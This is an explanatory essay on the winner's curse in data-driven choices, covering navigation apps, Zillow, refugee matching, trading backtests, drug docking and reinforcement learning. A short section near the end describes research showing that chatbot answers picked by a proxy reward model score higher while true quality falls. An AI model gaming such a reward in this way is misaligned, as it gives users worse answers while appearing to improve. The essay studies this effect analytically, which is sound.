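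The study's data cover 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB, so they also can't show what went wrong at Zillow in 2021. A comparison with its rival Opendoor lends some support to Zillow's own explanation. *One Year Later* (2022), an industry analysis, reports that Opendoor later wrote down nearly the same amount per home as Zillow, in a volatile housing market. But Opendoor's sellers could also choose whether to accept its offers, so the comparison doesn't rule out adverse selection.

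The two problems can also make each other worse. If a company's forecast for a whole city is too high, more owners will accept its offers, so it buys the most homes when it overestimates prices the most. Zillow's purchases in its last full quarter fit this pattern, though the company said limited capacity for renovation and resale had held back its sales. I suspect forecasting errors caused much of the loss and sellers' choices added to it, but we can't divide the loss between them using the published figures.

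### How broad should the term be?

Heicklen applies the term "adverse selection" beyond markets. In *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*, she told McKenzie that an open parking space in her part of New York is usually next to a fire hydrant or restricted that day. The tomatoes at the front of a shop's pile may be the ones other customers have rejected. She also describes an empty subway car on a crowded train, which is empty because the air conditioning has failed and the floor is filthy.

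She claims that such opportunities are worse than they look to someone who treats them as a random sample, because other people's choices have already filtered them. She doesn't claim that all of them are bad. The filtering happens even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Someone who finds an empty parking space should reason as the market maker does and ask why the space is still available. The case for using one broad term is that people make the same mistake in all these situations and can correct it in the same way.

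Her critics reply that adverse selection is a specific economic failure in which the informed side acts on what it knows, the owners of good cars withdraw, and deals that would have benefited both sides never happen. Several of her examples don't fit this description. A roommate can take the better bedroom, or relatives can eat the best leftovers, without any hidden information, and the result may even be the best one if they wanted those things more. The wheelbarrow example is a case of the winner's curse. One critic points out that most everyday purchases, such as a carton of milk, leave the buyer better off. Another argues that if everyone avoided neglected deals, those deals would become bargains.

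I think the critics are right about the economic term, because advice about parking spaces wouldn't lead anyone to predict that a market could disappear. But they dismiss the subway car example too quickly. The passengers in the crowded cars know something that the newcomer doesn't, even though they are competing with her for seats rather than selling her one. The milk example doesn't refute Heicklen either, since she claims only that deals are worse than they first appear, and in a well-stocked shop the difference is close to zero. She also accepts that selection can be favourable, as when a student who wants a small class finds that everyone else has chosen a different one.

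In one of her examples, adverse selection arises without anyone else knowing more. A bowl contains sweets in four flavours, and a woman has been eating the three she likes. When a friend throws her one at random, it will probably be the fourth flavour, because her own choices have left mostly that one in the bowl.

### Which kind the driver faces

The driver's situation is closer to the bowl of sweets than to the used-car market, because the app's search on her behalf, rather than a seller, picks out the glitch. A resident who uses phones to make her street look slow would be a rare exception.

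A road may be empty because locals avoid it. Suppose the app shows a clear side street next to a jammed main road at 5:30 p.m., and many of the drivers in the jam pass the turning every day. They may not realize that the street is clear, or they may know that it ends in a junction where turning left takes ten minutes. Suppose also that one in five such streets is useless at that hour, and that 90 percent of the useless streets are empty, compared with 30 percent of the useful ones. The chance that an empty street is useless is then (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 43 percent, up from 20 percent. The app may instead rate an empty street as a better route, because the few cars on it move quickly until they reach the junction. At three in the morning, when every street is empty, the driver can learn almost nothing from the lack of traffic.

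The two problems need different remedies. If the problem is noise in the app's own estimates, better data or shrinkage will help. A driver can treat a claimed saving of 8 minutes as 4 without making the side street any slower. But when Akerlof's buyer lowers his offer, the better cars leave the market and he still loses a quarter of what he pays. The market maker can't fix her problem by shrinking her estimate towards the prior either, because her estimate of $80 is already the prior.

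Better data would help these traders if it included what the other side knows, but gathering it takes time. In Buchak and colleagues' model, a home buyer with perfect information but slow offers would lose nearly all of its business, because owners sell to iBuyers for their speed.

Someone dealing with a better-informed party therefore also has to ask why the other party is offering the deal. Heicklen told McKenzie that she feels better about a parking space if she can ask the departing driver why he is leaving. If he has an appointment across town, the space is probably fine, but if parking there is about to become illegal, it isn't. A home seller who must move quickly for a new job has a good reason to accept a low offer, and Buchak and colleagues found that people who sold to iBuyers were more likely than others to leave the area afterwards. A driver considering a side street can ask why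 people don't use it if she knows someone who lives nearby.

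## What happens to an error after drivers act on it

The drivers who follow a navigation app also supply its data, so its recommendations affect which roads it later has data on. If the app overestimates a road's speed, it sends drivers there, and their slow trips correct the estimate. But if it underestimates the speed, drivers stay away, and the error can last for as long as they follow the app.

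### Errors that correct themselves and errors that don't

Suppose a freeway takes 30 minutes and a side-street route takes 33, but the app estimates the side streets at 26, the average of 30 old readings from quieter hours. The app recommends the side streets, and each driver who takes them adds a reading of 33. After 41 such trips the average rises above 30, and the app goes back to recommending the freeway. The 41 drivers have lost 3 minutes each, or about two hours in total.

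The app can also overestimate how long a route takes. If the side streets take 26 minutes but the app estimates 33, it recommends the freeway, nobody produces a new reading for the side streets, and the estimate stays at 33. If 200 app users make this trip every day and the side streets have room for them, they lose 4 minutes each, or more than 13 hours a day in total. None of them has reason to complain, because the freeway takes the 30 minutes that the app predicted. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which errors waste the most time.

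Waze's documentation describes a road where traffic moves at 12 mph at 5 p.m. and 60 mph at 10 a.m. Because the app sends morning drivers elsewhere, it never collects the readings that would correct its estimate of the morning speed.

A driver can break this loop by taking the road anyway, but the contributors point out two obstacles. Waze may discard old readings before enough new ones have built up. If one driver a week took the road at 10 a.m. and readings expired after 17 weeks, the app would never hold more than 17, which might be too few to calculate a separate average for the morning. Waze may also filter out abnormal speeds to exclude parked cars and GPS faults. That filter could reject the first accurate reading, since 60 mph is five times the app's estimate for the road.

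A busy road keeps producing readings whatever the app recommends, because some people ignore their apps and others live nearby. Errors that make a road look too slow therefore last longest on quiet streets.

Feedback also makes an earlier example less alarming. The commuter in that example lost 3 minutes on 68 days a year because the app kept underestimating the travel time on a side street, but the example assumed a new error every day. If the error had a lasting cause, such as speeds from the wrong time of day, a few dozen drivers' trips would correct it for everyone else. Waze's contributors may have seen this happen when the app stopped using side streets to avoid traffic lights. A false saving is more likely to persist if the error is too recent for anyone to have tested it, or if very few people drive on the street.

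### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as information restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the same asymmetry in people and organizations and calls it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

People and organizations often seem to dislike risk and change. Denrell and March showed that learning alone can produce this behaviour, which is usually attributed to character. Learners repeat what has worked and stop trying what hasn't, which biases them against options that are new or have variable results, even when those options are better on average.

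Suppose a freeway always takes 31 minutes, and a side street is equally likely to take 25 or 35, for an average of 30. Each driver uses the side street until her average time there rises above 31 minutes. Half of the drivers have a slow first trip and never return. By the third trip, five in eight have given up, and drivers' estimates for the side street average 31.7 minutes. Every trip was a fair sample of the street, but drivers stopped sampling when bad luck made it look slower than the freeway. If the side street always took 30 minutes, nobody would give it up.

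Denrell states in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who drop options they rate poorly correct their overestimates of an option's value but not their underestimates. He extends the theory to learners who use a poorly rated option less often instead of dropping it, which is closer to what happens with roads. If correcting an estimate takes 350 readings, a street with 50 app users a day supplies them in a week. If the app's low rating of the street cuts that to five users a day, it takes ten weeks.

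Drivers who learn separately don't all make the same mistake. In the example, three in eight still use the side street after three trips and could tell their neighbours about it. If they all relied on one app that followed the same rule, a single slow first reading could keep them all off the street.

### Roads that no car can finish

The app can correct a travel-time estimate that is too low only if drivers reach the end of the road. When a road is impassable, no phone records a time for it, so the collapsed bridge in Hickory could keep a believable travel time for nine years.

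The data can mislead even when a few cars get through. Suppose a road normally takes 4 minutes, and of ten cars that try it after a storm, nine get stuck and one gets through in 12 minutes. An app that counts only completed crossings records 12 minutes. If it also discards as abnormal any time that is at least triple the usual one, it goes on showing 4 minutes. In principle, an app could learn from phones that stop or turn back, but a stopped phone may belong to someone who has parked.

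Many drivers can follow the same bad recommendation, as happened near Denver on Sunday, June 23, 2019. A crash had caused a traffic jam on Peña Boulevard, the road to Denver International Airport, and Google Maps offered Connie Monsees a detour as she drove to pick up her husband. The app estimated 23 minutes for the detour. Its estimate for the usual route was 43 minutes according to CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap* (2019), or 47 according to WKBW's *Google Maps detour left about 100 cars briefly stranded*.

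The detour led onto a dirt road. It was sunny, but rain earlier in the weekend had turned the dirt to mud. A couple of vehicles got stuck, and about 100 others lined up behind them. The road was one car wide, and Monsees saw no way to turn around. Some drivers tried to pass through a field and hit a ditch. Monsees had all-wheel drive and got through with a torn wheel-well liner. Two people she had picked up on the way caught their flights.

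Google said it considers the size and directness of roads when it chooses routes, but that problems can arise from "unforeseen circumstances such as weather". It also said the road was not marked as private, but WKBW reported that the cities of Denver and Aurora described it as privately owned. A "road closed" sign was lying on its side there the next day, though neither city knew whether the road was closed.

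Google's explanation is plausible but incomplete. After the rain, any speed recorded on dry dirt was out of date. But the rain had fallen earlier in the weekend, so the app could have had newer readings if cars had been using the road. Very few probably had, since the boulevard is normally the better route.

A driver who looked for an independent cause of the jam would have found a real crash. The crash confirmed that the usual road was slow, but it was no evidence about the dirt road. Monsees did look for such evidence, and when she saw other cars ahead of her, she concluded that the dirt road must be fine. The cars would have been reassuring if their drivers had known the road, but many of them had presumably followed the same app, in which case they added almost nothing to its original estimate.

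Even a prompt correction might have come too late. If one car turned off every ten seconds, 100 would be on the dirt road within 17 minutes.

### When many drivers act on one reading

Crowding is worse when many drivers act on one reading before the next one arrives. Suppose 20 drivers a minute follow an app whose readings are 10 minutes old. About 200 cars will take the road that looks faster before the app shows the effect of the first car. By then that road may be slower, and the app sends the next 200 cars the other way.

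*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models these swings mathematically on two identical roads. Cars arrive at a constant total rate, and the travel time on each road rises steeply with the number of cars on it. Drivers tend to choose the road that was faster some time ago. In the main example, cars arrive at about 85 percent of the rate the two roads can handle, and one road starts with slightly more traffic than the other.

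With up-to-date information, the difference between the two roads soon disappeared. When the information was slightly delayed, traffic swung back and forth between the roads, but each swing was smaller than the last. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grew until one road jammed. Nearly all new arrivals then chose the other road, and it jammed too, although the two roads together had room for everyone.

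In this example, the model's equations give a critical delay of about 5.5 times the time it takes to drive the empty road. For a 10-minute road, that would be 55 minutes, much longer than the delay in a real app's data. But the model's drivers pay little attention to the app. Even when one road appears to be 10 minutes slower, 27 percent of them take the slower one. The table applies the same equations to a 10-minute road with drivers who follow the app more closely.

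| Drivers who choose a road that looks one minute slower | Delay beyond which the swings grow |
|---|---|
| 48% | 55 minutes |
| 43% | 12 minutes |
| 27% | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 1 minute |

The more closely drivers follow the app, the fresher its data must be. The delay also includes the time between choosing a route and reaching the road. A driver who picks a route at home and reaches the fork 15 minutes later is acting on data at least 15 minutes old, unless the app checks again on the way.

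Krall and colleagues also simulated individual cars on a five-by-five grid of streets, with 100 runs for each combination of delay and traffic level. Longer delays again caused jams at lower levels of traffic. They also gave travel times to only some of the drivers and let the others choose at random among the shortest paths. When the information was old, the grid could carry more traffic this way, because the random drivers didn't all rush to the same street. With very old information, the grid could carry more traffic when everyone chose at random than when everyone was informed. When the information was nearly current, leaving drivers uninformed made things worse.

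*Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario* (Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues, 2000), an earlier simulation study, also found that giving drivers information could destabilize traffic and make the whole system perform worse. Neither result was measured on real roads. Google's system predicts traffic up to an hour ahead, and drivers use different apps or none, both of which should reduce the swings. Krall and colleagues leave the size of the effect in real street networks to future work.

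People may also learn not to overreact. Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*, describe a laboratory experiment with 48 groups of six drivers. The members of each group chose between two routes 40 times under each of three conditions, in which all, half or none of them learned how crowded both routes had been in earlier rounds. Each driver on the first route added one point to the cost of using it, and each driver on the second added two. The best split was therefore four drivers on the first route and two on the second, which cost everyone 4 points.

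Giving everyone full information made the groups less efficient in the early rounds and more efficient in the later ones. Among groups that started with full information, the best split occurred in two successive rounds only 6 percent of the time at first, but 38 percent of the time in the last ten rounds. Among groups that started without information, the figure rose only from 10 to 11 percent. Over all 40 rounds, average costs were nearly equal, at 4.55 points with full information and 4.59 with none.

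So the early harm was real but small. But the players had an advantage over most drivers because their two routes never changed. Commuters can learn a familiar road in the same way, while the drivers stuck behind the crash on Peña Boulevard had no similar experience to learn from.

### Do apps send drivers out to collect data?

A road that drivers avoid produces no readings, so a navigation company has a motive to send a few drivers down it. A commenter on Palko's post at Observational Epidemiology suspected Waze of this, and thought it might happen when a quiet route should take nearly as long as the usual one. The commenter thought it would help the company and "perhaps the future you". In *Google Maps (& similar apps) Directions Algorithm*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, someone wondered whether apps add alternative routes to check for slowdowns and closures, but conceded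 that this might be far-fetched. Neither offers evidence, so this is conjecture, but it isn't absurd, because deliberate exploration is a standard remedy in other learning algorithms.

Indirect evidence weakly suggests that Waze doesn't send drivers down unfamiliar routes to learn how fast they are. Its contributors urge drivers to try new routes themselves, because the app might never discover a better route if everyone followed its directions. They would have less reason to ask if they believed the app was already testing new routes, though they don't know the company's algorithms. Waze also used to add a five-second penalty for junctions on new roads, which made it less likely to send drivers there.

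Google's experiment in 10 US cities changed people's routes to relieve congestion. According to Google Research, the modified algorithm also preferred alternatives on similar types of road. That is very different from moving drivers off a freeway onto residential streets to measure how fast those streets are.

Palko's detours don't fit the commenter's version well either. Palko thought they made sense only if the freeway had slowed a great deal, whereas a company trying to collect data with little delay to drivers would choose streets that added almost no time to the trip.

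Outsiders could request the same trip on many phones at once to test whether an app diverts some drivers to collect data. If a detour comes from an error in the estimates, all the phones should show it, but an app collecting data would need to divert only one or two. An app that spreads traffic to prevent crowding would also give the phones different routes, so the test would work best in the middle of the night, when the roads aren't crowded.

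## The same failure in other predictive algorithms

An agency that resettles refugees also selects for errors if it always picks the city with the best estimated outcome for a family. Those errors are harder to check than a navigation app's, because the agency can't send the same family to a second city the way a navigation company can send a car down a side street to time it. The agency sees how the family fares in one city and can only estimate how it would have fared in the others.

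Researchers have looked for this failure in refugee placement, stock trading, drug discovery, reinforcement learning and chatbots. The size of the gap they found and the quality of the evidence both vary widely.

### Placing refugees

Resettlement agencies in the United States send arriving refugees to local offices, and many record whether each person has a job after 90 days. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed choosing the locations by algorithm. A statistical model learns from past cases how age, education, English and country of origin relate to employment in each location. A second program assigns the new arrivals to maximize the predicted number who will have jobs, without sending any location more people than it can take.

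The easiest way to work out the benefit is to add up the model's predictions for the chosen locations and compare the total with actual employment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) calls this model-based evaluation and argues that nobody should rely on it. The program searches for pairs of person and place with high predictions, so it favours pairs whose predictions are too high. An evaluation that uses the same predictions then counts those errors as jobs.

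The practice is common in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. A keyword search found 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111 by title and abstract, and the researchers read those and kept 55. All but two used model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the decision with exactly the same model used to choose it. To support their results, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability when retrained on other samples. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimization.

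These are counts of papers whose method can exaggerate results, whether or not it did. The search was also more likely to find papers that reported a gain in the abstract, and exaggeration is most likely in those papers.

One repair is to choose with a model trained on half the data and evaluate the choice with a model trained on the other half. This works if the errors come from chance, because the two models will overrate different options. Bastani and colleagues give two examples in which it fails because both models make the same mistake.

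Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 as the dose reaches 1. An analyst with unlimited data on every dose fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line's typical error is less than 6 points, because it is badly wrong only for the highest 1 percent of doses. But the line is highest at a dose of 1, so the analyst picks that dose. The predicted benefit is 99.5, and the true benefit is zero. Refitting the line to fresh data would give the same wrong prediction.

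Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden collapse is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one variable. Dozens of personal characteristics and locations form many rare combinations, and a model can be wrong about these without losing much accuracy overall.

The other example uses a model of the right form, so the error can't come from fitting a line to a curve. Suppose an improvement of one standard deviation in English raises a person's chance of a job by 10 percentage points in each of two towns, but the agency has sent almost everyone to town B. The data can't show whether English matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a common safeguard against overfitting, penalizes large effects, so it splits this one in half, attributing 5 points to English in general and 5 points to English in B.

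The model therefore predicts that poor English does only half as much harm in town A as in B. For someone two steps below average, it predicts a loss of 20 points in B and 10 in A, though the true loss is 20 in both. The algorithm sends everyone with below-average English to A, and the evaluation reports an average gain of 2 points across all refugees, none of which is real. The model remains accurate on past cases because hardly any of them were in A. A second model trained on other refugees would split the effect the same way.

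To see how large such errors might be in practice, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial refugee problem in which no assignment could help. The simulated refugees had the characteristics reported in the 2018 study, and the 43 locations had the same relative sizes. Each person's chance of getting a job was the average of a personal score and a location score, so moving from one location to another changed everyone's chance by the same amount. Because every location was full, moving one person to a better place meant moving someone else out. The second person lost as much as the first gained, and the expected number of people with jobs stayed the same.

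The researchers trained models on 33,000 of these refugees and assigned groups of 1,000 others, 250 times. With the type of model from the 2018 study, the estimated employment gain was around 60 percent, compared with 22 to 75 percent in published studies of real refugees. Two other types of model exaggerated the gain less, but the researchers warn against calling them safer, since different settings reversed the ranking. Evaluating with models retrained on resampled data removed most of the error for one type, reduced it for another and had no effect on the third.

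This result shows that the evaluation can show a large gain when there is none, so a reported gain is weak evidence. Bastani and colleagues say the result doesn't prove that the real algorithms are useless.

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) can evaluate an assignment without using predictions. It uses only the people whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. It works if past placements were close to random, but it discards most of the data. If an agency had spread 1,000 people evenly over 43 locations, only about 23 would be where the algorithm would have sent them. An employment rate of 34 percent among 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

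Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the refugee studies before publishing it, and one team replied with such an evaluation. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) went back to the records of a large resettlement agency whose staff had placed people without regard to their job prospects. They used IPW and an augmented version, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the outcomes of people the staff had placed where the algorithm would have sent them. The table gives some of their estimates of the gain in employment, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

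| Data | Model's own estimate | IPW | Augmented IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 33.7% employed | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Same, with small locations combined | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| All of 2016 with a newer model, 34.2% employed | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

The model's own estimate is sometimes higher than the others and sometimes lower, so Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original result. They suggest that the true gain could even exceed the predicted one, because models like theirs pull extreme predictions towards the average and may have understated how much better some people do in some places.

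This is the same shrinkage that made the predicted gain too large in the example of the two towns, where the penalty created a difference that didn't exist. According to Bansak and colleagues, the penalty here flattened real differences, so the predicted gain was too small. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen, because that depends on which combinations are rare in the data.

The reply is fairly good evidence that matching refugees by algorithm helps, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps. The augmented estimate in the first row of the table has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 5-point exaggeration in the original figure could easily go undetected. The rows also aren't independent confirmations, because the estimates largely reuse the same past placements.

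### Trading strategies

Someone who picks a trading strategy by its past results gets an independent check by waiting. A backtest simulates what a strategy would have earned on past prices. Investors often summarize it by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. A strategy can have a high ratio because it exploits a lasting pattern or because it happened to suit the years in the test.

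*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that it takes relatively few attempts to find a strategy with an impressive backtest, and that the risk of fooling oneself rises with the number of attempts. Suppose every strategy is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and each backtest covers five years. The measured annual ratios will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. If the results are independent, the best of ten strategies will have a measured ratio of 0.69 on average, the best of 100 will have 1.12 and the best of 1,000 will have 1.45.

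An investor who knew that a ratio of 1.12 was the best of 100 versions could discount it. But analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so the investor usually can't tell whether a result is the only one or the best of a thousand.

The best-known measurement comes from Quantopian, a platform where users wrote and tested trading strategies. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 strategies with their later performance. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. No single measure of past performance explained more than 1 or 2 percent of the variation in later performance. Strategies with higher annual returns in the backtests tended to do slightly worse afterwards.

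Those figures partly reflect how short a time eight months is for judging a strategy. Chance gives an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over that period a variance of about 1.5. If the true ratios of the 888 strategies had a standard deviation of 0.5, and so a variance of 0.25, knowing every true ratio exactly would explain only 0.25 / 1.75, or 14 percent, of the variation in the later results. A fair benchmark for the backtests is therefore about 14 percent rather than 100 percent, and they fell far short of it.

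The Quantopian study tests whether backtests rank strategies correctly, but it doesn't directly show how much less the strategies earned than their backtests predicted. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* describes a study of that question, using 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73 percent. A strategy advertised with a ratio of 1.2 would typically have achieved about 0.3.

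Selection probably explains much of this fall, since a bank has little reason to promote a strategy with a poor backtest. Other investors may also have copied the strategies and competed away the profit, much as drivers crowd a shortcut, or markets may have changed. To separate these causes, we would need the live results of strategies that the banks tested and rejected. If those also earned less than in their backtests, something other than selection lowered their returns.

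### Screening molecules for drugs

Chemists looking for a new drug can also test their candidates, but they have billions to choose from and can usually test a few hundred at most. They often begin with docking, in which a program fits a model of each molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores how tightly it should bind. They then order the best-scoring molecules and test them in the laboratory.

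In 2016, chemists could choose from about 3.5 million in-stock molecules for docking. Suppliers now also list molecules that nobody has made yet but that they could make to order, and *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the catalogue at close to 100 billion.

In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (2023), Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet studied how the top of the ranking changes as the library grows. They docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, proteins that respond to chemical signals such as dopamine and serotonin. They then drew random samples of 100,000 to about a billion molecules from the results and recorded the 5,000 best scores in each.

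The scores kept improving, by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in the number of candidates. In earlier laboratory tests on two of the receptors, with about 500 molecules each, molecules with better scores were more likely to bind, up to a plateau. Screening more candidates should therefore have produced better drugs.

The very best score, however, improved faster than the rest. The researchers found that the molecules responsible scored well because of faults in the scoring, not because they fit the receptor unusually well. Some were bent into shapes that would take more energy to hold than the program had counted. For others, the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water, or had placed a hydrogen atom on the wrong part of the molecule. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98 percent of the top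 100 had a misplaced hydrogen atom. Below the top 100,000, such artefacts had almost disappeared.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts, which are rare and concentrated at the top of the ranking, from the ordinary errors of docking, which affect every score a little. In a navigation app, the ordinary errors would correspond to noise in travel times, and the artefacts to a glitch that makes a 15-minute road appear to take three minutes.

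Their simplest calculation shows why library size matters so much. It assumes that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that ranks above all the real candidates, and that the laboratory can test 100 molecules. A library of a million contains 10 artefacts, so 90 of the 100 tests go to real candidates. A library of a billion contains 10,000 artefacts, so all 100 tests go to artefacts. At the same rate, the 100 billion molecules now on sale would include a million artefacts.

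The researchers also simulated artefacts whose scores followed two distributions, one flat and one with a longer tail. In both cases, artefacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew. Taking some molecules from lower in the ranking reduced the artefacts' share from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent in the larger libraries.

The scoring is hard to fix. Chemists normally check a docking program on a small set of known molecules before a large screen, and an error that affects one molecule in 100,000 is unlikely to appear in that set. The errors also differ between proteins. The main problem was strained shapes for the dopamine receptor and wrongly placed hydrogen atoms for sigma-2, so chemists who had corrected the first could still have been misled by the second.

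Shoichet's group and its collaborators later looked for artefacts, which the drug discovery blog Practical Fragments (2024) describes as apparent winners that are completely inactive when tested. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), they rescored highly ranked molecules with slower methods that estimate binding in a different way. They then tested in the laboratory 39 molecules that the slower methods had flagged as artefacts and 89 that looked plausible. None of the 39 was active, compared with 57 percent of the 89.

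Allowing for chance, no more than about 7 percent of the flagged molecules are likely to be active. But the researchers chose how many of each kind to test, so we can't tell from the result what share of a normal top 100 are artefacts.

Other laboratory work shows that larger libraries can still be worth screening. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two screens against the bacterial enzyme beta-lactamase, one of 99 million molecules and the other of 1.7 billion. The larger screen had twice the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that worked), and its hits were more potent.

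The larger screen also found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because the researchers tested 1,521 molecules instead of 44. The hit rate is the fairer comparison, although the smaller screen's rate is imprecise because it is based on only 44 molecules.

The two findings are compatible. A larger library contains more good molecules as well as more artefacts. If the artefacts fill only the first hundred places in the ranking, a laboratory that tests 1,500 molecules can still reach the good ones. Chemists may also discard the most suspicious molecules before ordering any. Whether a larger library helps therefore depends on how far down the ranking the laboratory can test and how many artefacts it removes first.

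Ordinary errors remain common even in a successful screen. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that researchers had tested 1,293 high-ranking molecules against AmpC, a type of beta-lactamase, and that only 247, or 19 percent, were true inhibitors.

The same study tested whether newer programs could have distinguished the inhibitors from the inactive molecules. In a randomly chosen pair of one inhibitor and one inactive molecule, the docking score ranked the inhibitor higher 76.5 percent of the time. The figure was 68.1 percent for Boltz-2 and 60.5 percent for AlphaFold 3, two programs that use machine learning to predict how molecules and proteins fit together. Both could still be useful for checking docking results, because a less accurate program can expose an artefact if it doesn't share the fault that produced it.

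### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Unlike a docking program, which ranks its candidates once, it chooses an action at every step, and its errors can build on one another.

In Q-learning, a standard method, the program stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. After taking an action, it updates that action's value using the reward it received plus the highest estimated value among the actions available next. It usually multiplies that highest value by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

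Hado van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that Q-learning overestimates the value of what comes next because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is too high on average. In one of his tests, the algorithm played roulette, where every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average and the best action is to leave the table. Q-learning still rated the bets as profitable after long training.

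To see how the error builds up, suppose that a program chooses among ten actions at every step, that all of them are truly worth nothing, and that each estimate contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. At the last step, the highest estimate averages 1.54 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimate for each action one step earlier includes 0.95 × 1.54 = 1.46 points of this error. Picking the highest of ten adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.0. Ten steps from the end the total is 12.4, and over a very long sequence it approaches 1.54 / 0.05, or 30.8 points.

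The program chooses wrongly when this inflation is uneven. An action looks better if it leads to many options whose values are poorly known, because the estimate for one of them will probably be much too high. In roulette, for example, staying at the table can look better than leaving because staying keeps dozens of bets open, while leaving has a known value of zero.

When the program can act on its estimates, it gradually corrects those that are too high, just as the app corrects its estimate for an overrated side street after drivers take it. But in some fields, trying actions is too expensive or too dangerous. A program that learns how to treat patients from old hospital records can't test a treatment, so its most inflated estimates may be for treatments that doctors rarely used.

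Current methods for learning from fixed records are therefore designed to be cautious. According to Bastani and colleagues, some maximize a conservative lower bound on the improvement instead of its expected value, while others penalize a policy for departing too far from what people did in the past. Both approaches make the program less likely to choose an action merely because nobody has tried it.

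### Chatbot answers chosen by a reward model

Chatbot developers can't ask people to rate every possible answer, so they train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use it to rate the rest. They can use its scores to tune the chatbot, or have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, they optimize the score and hope that quality rises with it.

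Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when answers are selected by a reward model's predictions of human ratings in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked those answers with the large one. As selection became stricter, the smaller models' scores for the selected answers kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Increasing the smaller models' size or training data made the problem less severe.

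When the chatbot writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one, a simple formula describes the results:

true gain = *d* (*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the chatbot would normally write. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest when *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to zero when *d* is twice that.

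Because *d* grows very slowly with *n*, the gain declines gradually past its peak. If the peak is at 32 answers, choosing from four gives 75 percent of the maximum, and choosing from 1,000 still gives 71 percent. The gain disappears only at about 59,000 answers. A developer who checked quality at 32 answers and again at 100 might hardly notice that it had begun to fall.

The study's main weakness is that its standard of quality was itself a model. If the large model and the smaller ones both overrate long or confident answers, for instance, selecting for those traits raises both scores and looks like an improvement. True quality may therefore peak earlier than the results suggest.

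Gui and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 experiments by checking answers for correctness. Selection by score failed in only nine of their 65 cases. But no reward model chose among more than 32 answers, so accuracy could still decline in some of the other 56 cases if the models chose from more.

### How the cases compare

The table sets out three features that help to explain why the damage differs so much.

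| Field | Number of candidates | Typical error | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee placement | 43 locations for each person | The same mistake in every sample, where data are scarce | Past placements that happen to match |
| Trading | Often unknown | Luck in a limited record | Later returns, which are slow and noisy |
| Drug screening | Billions | Rare but very large | Laboratory tests of a few hundred molecules |
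| Reinforcement learning | Often few per step, but over many steps | Noise that builds up | The reward from trying the action, where that is safe |
| Chatbot answers | Up to 32 in the 2026 tests | Depends on the task | Human ratings, or checking the answer |

Adding candidates does far more harm with some kinds of error than with others. If errors follow a bell curve, going from a million candidates to a billion raises the largest error from about 4.9 standard deviations to about 6.1. But the same increase in a molecule library multiplies the number of artefacts by a thousand. This is why docking could work well for years with libraries of a few million molecules and then, with much larger ones, produce a top 100 that was almost entirely false.

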